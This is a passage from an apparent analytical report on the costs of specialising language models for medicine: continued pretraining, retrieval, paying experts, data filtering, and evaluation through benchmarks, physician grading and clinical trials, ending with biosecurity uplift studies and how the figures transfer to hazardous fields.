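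A small model costs little to improve but reaches a lower level. After training, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had a preference score of 0.16 against the untrained 7-billion-parameter version, where 0.5 means the two are equally preferred. Training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score against the untrained 14-billion-parameter version from 0.26 to 0.46, nearly matching it.

The results were poorer on HealthBench, a test that scores answers against criteria written by physicians. Only two of the eight models clearly ended above their starting scores, and the better of these, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, went from about 0.155 to 0.18. The German version had 180 prompts, most of them machine-translated, so small changes mean little, but there is no sign of a large improvement. Doll and colleagues suggest that continued pretraining alone is unlikely to be the best method where factual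 precision matters most, and they recommend adding retrieval from curated medical sources.

### Looking facts up instead

Retrieval gives a model facts when it answers a question, without changing its parameters. A program splits a collection of documents into passages and stores each one with a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question arrives, the program finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's and adds them to the prompt, so the model can use them in its answer. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), companies now usually use this method when they want a model to answer questions about their own documents. The survey identifies the main weakness as the model's tendency to quote a passage faithfully even when it has been given the wrong one.

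For recent facts, retrieval can do far better than a small amount of continued pretraining. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested three 7-billion-parameter models on questions about events in 2024, after their training data ended. Mistral-7B scored 27.6% before either method was applied, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Continued pretraining on articles about the events raised this to 32.0%, and retrieval raised it to 65.4%. The continued pretraining updated only a small set of added parameters, so updating all the parameters might have done better.

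Fine-tuning on questions about the same events scored highest, at 81.3%, which seems to contradict Gekhman and colleagues. But language models wrote both the training and the test questions from the same passages, so the two sets may share many facts. The fine-tuned model may also have learned to spot features of machine-written correct answers.

Retrieval can also help with text the model has already trained on. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained models with up to 3 billion parameters and gave them document collections of different sizes to search. Searching text from their own training data gave 72 to 92% of the benefit of searching new text, so much of the benefit of retrieval comes from making old information usable again. A collection with one token per model parameter was typically enough for 91% of the largest gain. Larger models might behave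 differently.

Training can match retrieval, but it takes a lot of text. In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a 70-billion-parameter model write documents and questions about 265 stories totalling about 1.75 million tokens. They estimate that, to match retrieval, a 14-billion-parameter model would need 102 times as much generated text as the stories contained, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model 813 times as much. Both figures are extrapolated beyond the amounts the team tested on these models.

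By the compute rule, training either model takes about 1.5 × 10^19 operations, roughly ten H100-hours or $20, because the smaller model needs more tokens but proportionally less compute for each. Writing the training text would cost more, about $34 for the larger model and $270 for the smaller one, assuming the same chip utilisation, which is probably generous. Preparing the stories for retrieval would cost about 18 cents, at the $0.10 per million tokens that *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues, 2026) uses for that step.

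These sums are all small because the collection is small. Expanding Meditron's 48.1 billion tokens a hundredfold would produce 4.8 trillion, nearly as many as Intern-S1's team used. Most of Meditron's text was probably not new to its base model, but trillions of tokens might not be excessive for an entirely new subject.

Retrieval costs more each time someone asks a question, since the model has to process the added passages. Sturm and colleagues, mostly at the carmaker BMW, worked out when this is worth paying for. They calculated the full cost of getting a correct answer, including the time of the person using the system:

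cost = (G + V + H × (1 − R) × (1 − S)) ÷ (1 − R × (1 − S))

G is the cost of running the system once, V is the cost of checking its answer, and H is the cost of a person finding the answer without the system. S is the share of answers that are correct, and R is the chance that a user tries again after a wrong one. The team set V at 10 cents and H at $1. If users never try again, the cost per question is G + V + H × (1 − S), so raising accuracy from 50% to 90% saves 40 cents. At the prices they list, answering a question about a car manual with GPT-4o costs about half a cent with retrieval and a quarter of a cent without it, a difference that hardly matters if retrieval improves the answers.

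Retrieval had the lowest overall cost in their tests. Fine-tuning was cheap too, at an estimated $11.86 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but it didn't improve the answers as much. On a harder set of vehicle-defect records, an unadapted model cost $1.43 per correct answer, more than paying a person to do the work. The comparison may favour retrieval, because GPT-4o wrote each question from a single passage, which makes the right passage easier to find. The team also used older models.

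Training still improves results when retrieval is available. Averaged over their tests, Han and colleagues' trained models with retrieval scored 9.1% higher, in relative terms, than untrained models with retrieval. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that continued pretraining on generated text raised a Llama 3 8B model's score from 39.5% to 56.2% on questions about a small set of documents. That improvement was more than 80% of the gain from retrieval alone, and combining the two worked better than retrieval alone.

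With retrieval, making a fact available to a model takes little more than having the right document. Someone still has to supply that document, and the search program can only measure how closely a passage resembles the question, not whether it is correct. In medicine, a trained person still has to decide which guidelines are current and which papers to trust.

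## Who writes and checks the data: the cost of expert labour

Developers need experts for three kinds of work: choosing sources, such as the guidelines and papers a medical model should rely on; writing new material, such as questions with good answers; and grading or correcting what a model has written.

How expert costs grow depends on the task. A physician can write a few answers an hour at most, so each extra example costs about as much as the last. An expert who helps write rules for selecting text may need only a few days, and a program can then apply those rules to billions of tokens. Grading an answer is usually quicker than writing one, but someone still has to read every answer.

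### What it would cost to write the text again

Developers have mostly paid nothing for the text they use in pretraining and continued pretraining. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what it would have cost to pay people to write the text used to train 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They assumed that writers produce 30 words a minute and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At those rates, each word costs about a fifth of a cent. The estimated cost of the text was 10 to 1,000 times the cost of training the model, which included hardware, energy and sometimes staff. For DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, it was about 6,000 times.

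Both assumptions deliberately keep the estimate low. Thirty words a minute is an ordinary typing speed and leaves no time for thought or research. At these rates, a 300,000-word textbook would cost $642 to write, and the 40 million words of the Encyclopaedia Britannica would cost $85,560. The fifteenth edition actually cost $32 million before printing, nearly 400 times as much.

The estimate may also be too high, because Kandpal and Raffel set out to price an equally useful dataset but count words and ignore quality. A developer who had to pay for every word would presumably order far fewer and leave out most of what is on the web.

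Economists call this kind of figure a replacement cost, meaning the cost of making something again from scratch. Almost nobody pays it, because a copy of the original does as well. Some publishers have sold licences to AI companies, but most authors have received nothing. Kandpal and Raffel argue that developers should pay them. They also give the opposing view, that a model is like an engineer who learns something from a blog post, gets promoted and owes the blogger nothing.

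Meditron's training text contains 48.1 billion tokens, or about 36 billion words if a token averages three-quarters of a word. Writing that much at 30 words a minute would take 20 million hours and cost $77 million, almost 3,000 times the $27,000 estimated earlier for renting the chips. At Britannica's cost per word, it would cost $29 billion.

A downstream actor can download most of the same papers. Cleaning them takes work, and some are behind paywalls, but public literature is nearly free to that actor, whatever it cost to produce. However, a web crawl can't collect knowledge that nobody has written down, such as how an experienced nurse can tell that a patient is getting worse before the monitors show it. A developer who wants that knowledge has to pay the nurse to write it down, or to judge a model's answers until the model learns it.

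Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, says that professional work depends on knowing how people actually do a task and how a particular company wants it done, and that no model inherently has either kind of knowledge. Foody has an interest in making this claim because he runs Mercor, which sells access to experts. His customers' spending is better evidence, since the developers of the leading general models have already trained on a large part of the public web and still spend heavily on experts.

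### What specialists earn

Each major AI laboratory spends roughly $1 billion a year on data that people produce for training, according to Lu (2025) in *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models*. Lu, who writes for a recruitment company, takes the figure from a 2025 investigation by *Time*. Revenue at the companies that supply the experts makes the figure fairly believable. Weinberg and Hornstein report in *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, and that makers of general models paid about 91% of it. In another article, they put the AI-training revenue of Handshake, a competitor, at an annual rate of nearly $1 billion, up from $550 million in January.

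Hourly pay varies widely. *The AI Training Rate Card*, published by AITraining.jobs, collects the rates advertised on these companies' job boards. The table shows the highest and lowest platform medians in each of four fields for the four weeks to 4 December 2026.

| Field | Highest median per hour | Lowest median per hour | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 | $37 | 15 |
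| Law | $141 | $20 | 11 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 | $18 | 17 |
| Software and IT | $110 | $30 | 18 |

Some of the spread arises because platforms recruit in different countries and because "medicine and nursing" covers very different jobs. But even among jobs open to US residents, the highest-paying platform typically advertised more than four times as much as the lowest-paying one for the same kind of work. A developer could therefore save a lot by comparing platforms, if the cheaper experts are good enough.

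The median advertised rate across all fields is $50 an hour, according to AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*. Qualified people cost more. Mercor gives its own average as $90 an hour, slightly above the $86 that Fortune (2026) reported in January. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* puts the average for AI trainers in general at about $31. At the top end, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising $400 an hour for attorneys. These are mostly advertised rates, and nobody publishes how many hours people work at them.

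The buyer also pays the middleman. Mercor pays its contractors about two-thirds of its revenue, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of the same financial documents. At that rate, the buyer pays about $270 an hour for an expert who earns $180.

Downstream developers may benefit from this spending without paying for it. Foody lists developers of open models among Mercor's customers, and anyone can download those models' weights, including whatever they learned from paid experts. He also says that a company starting from a capable open model can post-train it with a fraction of the resources that frontier developers need. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the claim fits the results from small fine-tuning sets.

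### A thousand answers from physicians

Suppose a developer wants 1,000 medical questions with physician-written answers. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of an expert's answer from the qualification required, the hourly pay of someone who has it and the time the answer takes. The first two are fairly easy to find. An older Mercor listing, quoted in gadallon's *Is Mercor the Future of the (White Collar) Gig Economy?*, offered US physicians and physician assistants $200 an hour for a short survey, close to the $180 at the top of the table above.

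The time is harder to estimate. Typing 300 words at 30 words a minute takes 10 minutes, which is a lower limit. An upper limit is the several hours that each task took on a Mercor project described in 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Hundreds of people on the project wrote questions that users might ask, ideal answers, and detailed criteria for what made an answer ideal, and other workers then reviewed each task. The article is a Chinese version of a report that beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy* attributes to *The Verge* and *New York Magazine*.

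The cost to the buyer is then:

cost = answers × (writing hours + review hours) × hourly pay × 1.5

The factor of 1.5 accounts for the middleman's share. Only the typing speed, the pay and the "several hours" come from published sources, so the other times in the table are assumptions.

| Work on each answer | Total hours | Cost at $37 an hour | Cost at $180 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes of typing, no review | 167 | $9,300 | $45,000 |
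| 30 minutes of writing, 10 of review | 667 | $37,000 | $180,000 |
| 3 hours on answer and criteria, 1 of review | 4,000 | $222,000 | $1,080,000 |

Based on the estimate for *LIMA*, fine-tuning a large model on 1,000 examples costs about $6 in chip time. Even the cheapest set in the table costs more than a thousand times as much. By contrast, GPT-4o wrote the *MedReason* explanations for 11 cents each, or $110 per thousand.

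These prices help explain why developers rarely commission large fine-tuning sets. At $180 an hour and on the terms in the table's top row, Me-LLaMA's 214,000 instruction samples would have cost almost $10 million. A hospital can ask its own doctors to do the work, but they then have less time for patients.

### Sorting text with a small model

Developers have reduced expert labour the most in selecting text. A stronger model grades a sample of web pages, and a small model trained on those grades can then sort billions of pages, as with Intern-S1 and the German medical models.

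Ostapenko and colleagues describe the method in detail for medicine and mathematics. They wrote a marking scheme that gives each page up to five points. The first criterion is whether the page contains any medical information, and the last is whether it would be of great value to professionals. They compared several wordings of the scheme by labelling 100,000 pages. They then used the best wording to grade 500,000 pages with Llama 3 70B, and trained a small BERT model to predict the grades.

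Their cost formula covers this sorting and an optional second step, in which another model writes new text based on the pages they keep. Rearranged slightly, it is:

curation cost = F + m × (R × s + k × g)

F is the one-off cost of grading the sample and training the small model, and m is the number of tokens kept. R is the number of tokens the small model reads for each one kept, and s is the cost of reading one. The last two terms cover the rewriting, where k is the number of new tokens for each token kept and g is the cost of generating one. Reading or generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter.

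The team's medical figures can be put into the formula. They kept 2.25 billion tokens from pages with the highest scores, which meant sorting 22 tokens for every one kept, and a 3-billion-parameter model rewrote them into another 2.78 billion. With the H100 speed and price used throughout, the costs are roughly as follows:

- Grading 500,000 pages of about 2,250 tokens each with Llama 3 70B: 1.6 × 10^20 operations, or $210.
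- Sorting 49.5 billion tokens with a BERT model of the usual 110 million parameters: 1.1 × 10^19 operations, or $15.
- Writing 2.78 billion new tokens: 1.7 × 10^19 operations, or $23.

The total is about $250, though chips usually generate text well below the speed assumed here. Training costs more, at about $2,850 for a 7-billion-parameter model. The team made the medical text 10% of the training mix, so using all 5 billion medical tokens once requires training on 50 billion tokens.

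The saving comes almost entirely from having a model grade the sample. At two minutes a page, people would need nearly 17,000 hours to grade 500,000 pages. That would cost more than $800,000 at the median rate of $50 an hour, or $3 million at a physician's rate of $180.

The method selects text that reads like good medical writing. The marking scheme includes accuracy, but Llama 3 70B can judge that only from what it learned in training, and the small model learns only which pages got high grades. A confidently written page with a wrong dose could easily pass. Keeping only the top-scoring pages gave worse results than ordinary pretraining text, apparently because the pages were too alike. A pass mark of 2.5 out of 5 worked best.

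Experts would not necessarily have chosen better, since doctors' advice on what makes a good paper did not improve Meditron. People can still help by checking the automatic filter. Ostapenko and colleagues mention a mathematics project that collected 120 billion tokens by alternating automatic filtering with human review.

### Models that write the training data

Models can also replace experts as writers. GPT-3.5 wrote all of TinyGSM, a collection of 12.3 million school-level word problems, with solutions in the form of short computer programs, that Ostapenko and colleagues used for mathematics. If GPT-3.5 has 175 billion parameters, as the team assumes, generating the collection took 6.3 × 10^20 operations, or about $850 of H100 time. At five minutes per problem, teachers would need about a million hours to write the same number.

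The team warns that generating 100 billion tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model could cost $500,000 to $1 million, but the figures they give for the calculation produce about $26,000. Slow generation might account for some of the difference, though they don't say so. Even $1 million is well under the $160 million that 75 billion words would cost at Kandpal and Raffel's rates.

So price is rarely the obstacle to using synthetic data, meaning text that a model has generated, but repetition can be. The rewritten medical pages repeated the same phrases more often than the filtered ones, and the team thinks this is why the rewritten pages fell behind in longer runs. Better methods can delay this. For one version of TinyGSM, programs that wouldn't run were discarded and another model reworded the rest. This version did worse than the original on small budgets but kept improving for longer.

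The bigger difficulty is knowing which answers are right. Erol and colleagues calculate the cost of a correct answer by dividing the cost of one attempt by the chance that it succeeds. If a model can't solve a problem at an acceptable price, they use an expert instead, whom they assume to be right nearly every time. With the best of the models they tested, which date from 2024 and early 2025, a correct answer cost 11 cents for a simple word problem and about $8 for a graduate-level science question. Current models are much better and would presumably reduce the cost of answering the science question.

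But C ÷ R assumes that someone can recognise the correct answer for free. That is close to true in arithmetic, and in software, where a program can run the code. In other fields a person may have to look at every attempt, at a cost V, and the formula becomes:

cost per correct answer = (C + V) ÷ R

If a model's attempt at an answer costs 1 cent and a physician earning $180 an hour takes five minutes to check it, the check costs $15. Each correct answer then costs about $30 if half the model's answers are right, and about $17 if 90% are. The physician would earn the same $30 for typing a 300-word answer without a pause. Making the model more accurate reduces the cost per correct answer far more than making it cheaper to run, but even a perfect model would leave the $15 unless the developer stopped checking.

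Developers often stop checking generated data, check only a sample, or have another model check it. How risky this is depends on how good models already are in the field. On Mercor's website, the best score was 27.4% on 1,749 legal tasks built by attorneys and 71.5% on a set of accounting tasks. A gap that wide suggests that a developer could rely on generated data much sooner in accounting than in law, although Mercor sells expert labour and may prefer tests that models fail.

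Mercor and others are also building simulated workplaces in which an AI agent can practise and a program scores the result. 茄子 reports that some researchers expect these to replace human feedback in some settings. Someone who knows the job still has to decide what the program should count as success, so experts design the test instead of working on individual answers. That would save a lot of labour if one test can score thousands of attempts.

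Human experts and the people who stand in for them make mistakes too. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026) had crowd workers, students, an expert and a language model label sentences from German restaurant reviews. The labels recorded which aspects of a restaurant a sentence commented on, such as food or price, and whether the comment was favourable. Two of the students misread the instructions and marked every aspect that a sentence didn't mention as "neutral". The expert reviewed 1,435 labels from an earlier version of the dataset and changed or removed 7% of them. Even the two experienced annotators who produced the reference answers had to keep revising the guidelines as they disagreed on new cases.

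These were simple judgements about restaurants, and medical ones leave more room for disagreement. For each sentence, the team took a majority vote among three students, and did the same with five runs of the language model. Voting among several people helps when their mistakes are independent. Voting among runs removes the model's random errors, but if the model misinterprets the instructions or has learned something false, most of the runs will probably contain the same mistake, and the vote won't correct it.

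## How anyone can tell that the capability is real: the cost of evaluation

Developers also need experts to find out whether training has worked. They have to test the model throughout a project, because a change in the training text can make it worse. In one of the Meditron team's trials, for example, adding computer code to the training text made the model worse.

Frequent testing is affordable only if each test is cheap. For each of Doll and colleagues' German medical models, judging 18 saved copies on 216 prompts took 3,888 comparisons. If a physician spent five minutes on each comparison, at the buyer's rate of $270 an hour, the total would be about $87,000 per model. By comparison, the chip time to train the 7-billion-parameter model cost about $500.

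Doll and colleagues used GPT-5-mini as the judge instead. Its preferences stabilised before the models' factual accuracy did, so they advise against relying on such judgements alone to decide when a model has finished adapting or is ready for use. More informative tests exist, but most are more expensive.

### Multiple-choice exams

Marking an exam takes almost no human labour, because someone has already written the answer key. If a 70-billion-parameter model processes 5,000 tokens for each of MedQA's 1,273 questions, including its reasoning, the whole exam takes

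2 × (70 × 10^9) × 1,273 × 5,000 ≈ 8.9 × 10^17 FLOPs

Running the exam takes an estimated 0.6 H100-hours, or about $1.20. Even if slow text generation makes the real cost several times higher, a developer can afford to run it after every change.

One problem is contamination, where the model has already seen the test questions in training. A developer who collects medical web pages for continued pretraining could easily collect exam questions with them. Nananukul and Kejriwal's results suggest that memorisation adds little to the strongest models' MedQA scores, but a developer can't assume the same for every model and test. A new exam would avoid the problem, but one as long as MedQA would cost about $230,000 at the $180 estimated earlier for each reviewed, physician-written item.

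Hospitals have a cheaper source of unseen questions, because their records show what happened to each patient afterwards. These tests can also mislead, as Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026) explains. Some models trained on records estimate a patient's risk by generating, say, 100 possible futures and counting how many include a return to hospital. If 60 do, the estimated risk is 60%, which is misleading unless about 60% of such patients actually return. A model may also rely on administrative clues, such as discharge codes, instead of the patient's condition. Checking for both problems takes some extra analysis, but much less expert time than writing new questions.

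### Answers graded by physicians

Open-ended answers are closer to what doctors and patients want from a model, but someone has to judge them. Google used panels of clinicians to grade answers from Med-PaLM, its early medical model. Each new version of a model gives new answers, so the developer needs the panel again.

OpenAI reduced this repeated work in HealthBench, released in 2025, by having physicians write marking criteria in advance, which a language model can then apply to any number of answers. The test contains 5,000 health conversations, developed with 262 physicians from 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). They cover 26 specialties and 49 languages, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports. At $180 per conversation, the physicians' work would have cost about $900,000, but other developers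 can use the test for free.

A good average on HealthBench can hide dangerous failures. The survey reports that the best models' average scores doubled within a year, but that their worst-case performance was a third lower. The models were still unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information.

Criteria written by physicians may be harder to satisfy with style alone. Only two of Doll and colleagues' eight models clearly improved on HealthBench, and those two also made the clearest gains on factual questions. GPT-5-mini, by contrast, came to prefer the adapted versions of almost all eight. Two models are weak evidence, but they support paying physicians to write the criteria, even if a model applies them.

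Tests also become less informative as models improve, and harder ones take more expert time to write. For OpenAI's successor test, *HealthBench Professional*, three or more physicians wrote and revised the criteria for each conversation in three phases. OpenAI also chose examples that were difficult for its own best models. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many biology tasks no longer provide useful information, although a harder set still distinguishes between models.

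Small improvements are especially expensive to confirm. Suppose experts choose the better of two models' answers, and the models are about equally good. Ignoring ties, the 95% margin of error on each model's share of wins is roughly

margin ≈ 0.98 ÷ √n

where n is the number of comparisons. With 216 comparisons, the margin is almost 7 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many comparisons, and reducing it to 2.5 points takes about 1,540. At five minutes each, a physician's time for these would cost about $35,000, more than the $27,000 estimated for the chips to train Meditron-70B.

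### Comparisons with doctors

A score doesn't show whether a model is good enough to be useful, so some developers compare their models with professionals. In a blinded comparison, the graders don't know whether a person or a model wrote each answer, which makes it harder for them to favour one side. The developer has to pay professionals to write answers as well as grade them. If a doctor spends half an hour on each of 200 cases, and two other doctors each spend ten minutes grading the doctor's answer and ten grading the model's, the work takes 233 hours and costs about $63,000.

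OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 beat doctors on its professional benchmark even when they had unlimited time and web access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The result is less convincing because OpenAI developed both the test and the model. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) reports that many claims of "superhuman" performance rely on narrow tests that leave out the uncertainty and missing information of everyday care.

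A model that outperforms doctors may still not help them much. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, and did worse than the AI alone. In another, physicians who used a language model were only slightly better at diagnosis than those who didn't, and the model alone did better than either group.

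### Trials with patients and clinicians

Bean and colleagues tested whether members of the public could use a model to assess symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the best response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain each one. The team randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home.

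Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group did better than the people using models, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. People using a model were also no better than the control group at choosing what to do.

Much of the models' knowledge did not reach the users' final answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73% of the conversations. When they failed to, it was often because users had not mentioned important symptoms. Users then left many of the correct suggestions out of their final answers. About 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, compared with 39% of those users listed, so users were only slightly better than chance at picking out the correct ones.

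Cheaper tests would not have predicted this result. The team selected 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the scenario. The team also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated users named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and they had difficulty with different scenarios than real people did.

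The models in this trial date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information. The participants were also acting out symptoms instead of feeling them. But the trial shows that testing a model with real people can be fairly cheap. Participants received £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total, though the researchers' and doctors' time would have cost much more.

Trials in working clinics are far larger. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without a tool that checks clinicians' notes and warns them of possible mistakes. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. The team enrolled 9,691 patients and recorded whether their treatment failed within 14 days.

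The tool improved the notes. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they judged the treatment plan appropriate were 1.7 times as high when the clinician had used the tool. But treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so it is unclear whether the tool reduced failures.

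Experts rated 92% of a sample of 1,000 serious warnings as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 20% of them. The experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 72% of cases.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) had earlier compared 39,849 visits with and without the same tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here*. The two results are compatible. Treatment succeeds for about 98% of patients at these clinics, so a tool could prevent many mistakes without measurably changing how patients fare.

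The AI cost 4 cents per patient, or less than $200 for everyone in the AI group's main analysis. Labour must account for nearly all the expense of such a trial. Reviewing the 2,000 visits and 1,000 warnings would take 250 hours at five minutes each, and staff also had to enrol thousands of patients and follow them up. The model was GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public (2026), and OpenAI had released much better models by the time the results appeared.

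A smaller clinical study costs less but leaves more questions unanswered. Google tested a medical chatbot on 98 patients at a Boston clinic before their appointments, while doctors watched every conversation live. Its suggestions matched the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the doctors never had to stop a conversation for any of the preset safety reasons, but they corrected or added to as many as six. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the chatbot improved care.

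### Novices in a laboratory

Safety researchers use similar trials to find out whether AI makes people more capable in fields where skills can be misused. They often call this effect "uplift", although *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word because it implies that the effect is always an improvement.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks with low-risk materials. Three core tasks safely modelled work that can also have dangerous uses. The team randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, and 76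 to use the internet alone. The assessors didn't know which group each participant was in.

Four of the 77 participants with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was 69% against 55%, just short of statistical significance. Participants with AI also tended to get further through each task. The team combined the results and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

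The trial was too small to settle the question because so few participants finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. They could easily have missed a moderate benefit, though probably not a huge one.

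Many experts expected a larger effect because the models had done well on biology benchmarks, according to *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology*, a summary from Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. Experts usually write the benchmark questions, in technical language that a novice would not use. Participants who used AI more did no better on the one task where the team could test this, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the control group became more convinced that the models would have helped.

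Results from mid-2025 may understate what current models can do, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case. But the trial was easier than real work in that the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to combine the tasks into a single project.

Repeating the study for every new model would be expensive. Participants attended an average of 37 sessions each, or about 22,600 hours in total. Paying them even $15 an hour would cost about $340,000, before staff, equipment or laboratory space. According to Turner's *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*, a study large enough to give a clear answer costs millions and is out of date when the next model appears.

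Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, describes a proposal for getting more information from such trials by Jasper Götting of SecureBio, an organisation that builds biology benchmarks. Researchers would record in detail how participants used a model and where it helped or failed them, then look for benchmark tasks that show the same strengths and failures. If scores on those tasks rise and fall with people's success in trials, evaluators could test each new model at about a tenth of the cost. They would still need occasional trials to check that the relationship held.

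*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), by Turner, reviews the literature on what biosecurity evaluations measure and how far this is from an estimate of real-world risk. Turner's earlier *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) describes a gap even between two kinds of human trial, with a small effect in Hong and colleagues' laboratory and large gains for novices on computer-based tasks. SecureBio calls the link between benchmark scores and real-world risk an open question in its *2025 in Review*. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model would help a novice in practice, but one underpowered trial is also weak evidence that it wouldn't.

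### Skipping the evaluation

A developer who doesn't care whether a model is safe for patients can skip the clinical trial and most of the other evaluation, or run the public exams for a few dollars. The full cost of medical evaluation therefore shouldn't be added to the price of every specialised model.

How much the developer loses depends partly on how easy failures are to notice. A faulty program often fails as soon as someone runs it, but a wrong dose in a treatment plan may go unnoticed until the patient becomes ill, and by then it may be hard to tell what went wrong.

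Without evaluation, the developer also doesn't know how far to trust the model. Suppose a job has ten steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and its errors are independent. The chance that every step is right is p^10, which is about 60% if p is 95% and about 11% if p is 80%. Someone who has never measured p can't easily tell these two models apart by reading their answers. Participants in Bean and colleagues' trial were poor at picking out correct suggestions, so an unqualified user's common sense probably can't make up for missing tests. A qualified user could catch more of the errors, but then the developer still needs an expert.

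A small trial is a possible compromise. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a randomised study in which five people tried to reproduce the computations in 20 scientific papers, with or without the help of AI agents. They worked faster with the agents and recovered more easily when they got stuck. But all five were co-authors and knew when they were using AI, and the team had no answer key for checking the reproductions. A developer could run a similar trial in a few weeks to find out whether a model saves time, but would still need another way to check its answers.

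Skipping evaluation can also waste the money spent on training. Some of the medical models that Jeong and colleagues tested did worse than their base models. Without that comparison, a developer could pay for the extra training and end up using a worse model than the free one they started with.

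## Whether these figures carry over to hazardous fields

Medicine is an unusually easy field to specialise a model in. Millions of papers are free to read, physicians can be hired through job boards, exams come with answer keys, and hospitals record what happened to each patient. Someone who wanted a model with real competence in a hazardous field, such as the parts of biology that could help a person make a weapon, would lack some of these advantages. But they would also avoid some of medicine's costs, because strong general models already contain a lot of biological knowledge and they would not need to run a clinical trial.

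So the cost of specialising a model in medicine could underestimate or overestimate the cost in hazardous fields. Safety assessments published since August 2025 provide some evidence, but most of it concerns biology, and much of it comes from companies deciding whether to release their own models.

### Public text and unwritten skill

Dangerous uses of biology depend largely on the same published science as useful ones. The US National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) concludes that restricting large swaths of data from AI training would be impractical and more likely to hinder research. Text on the underlying science should therefore cost a developer about as much as medical text, which requires little spending beyond collecting and cleaning it.

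Text on the hazardous part is probably scarcer. Governments classify some of it, and laboratory workers leave much of what they know unwritten. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two tests of this "tacit" knowledge. The questions in the first are obscure to outsiders, because answering them involves tracking down a paper's authors or knowing people in the field. For the second, scientists with doctorates wrote out laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that were not available online, then introduced mistakes for the model to find.

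Twelve other scientists with doctorates also took the second test. Their 80th percentile score was 36.4%, and every model scored lower. Apparently even experts often can't tell from a written description what went wrong in someone else's experiment. If that skill comes from doing experiments, training a model on more text might not help much.

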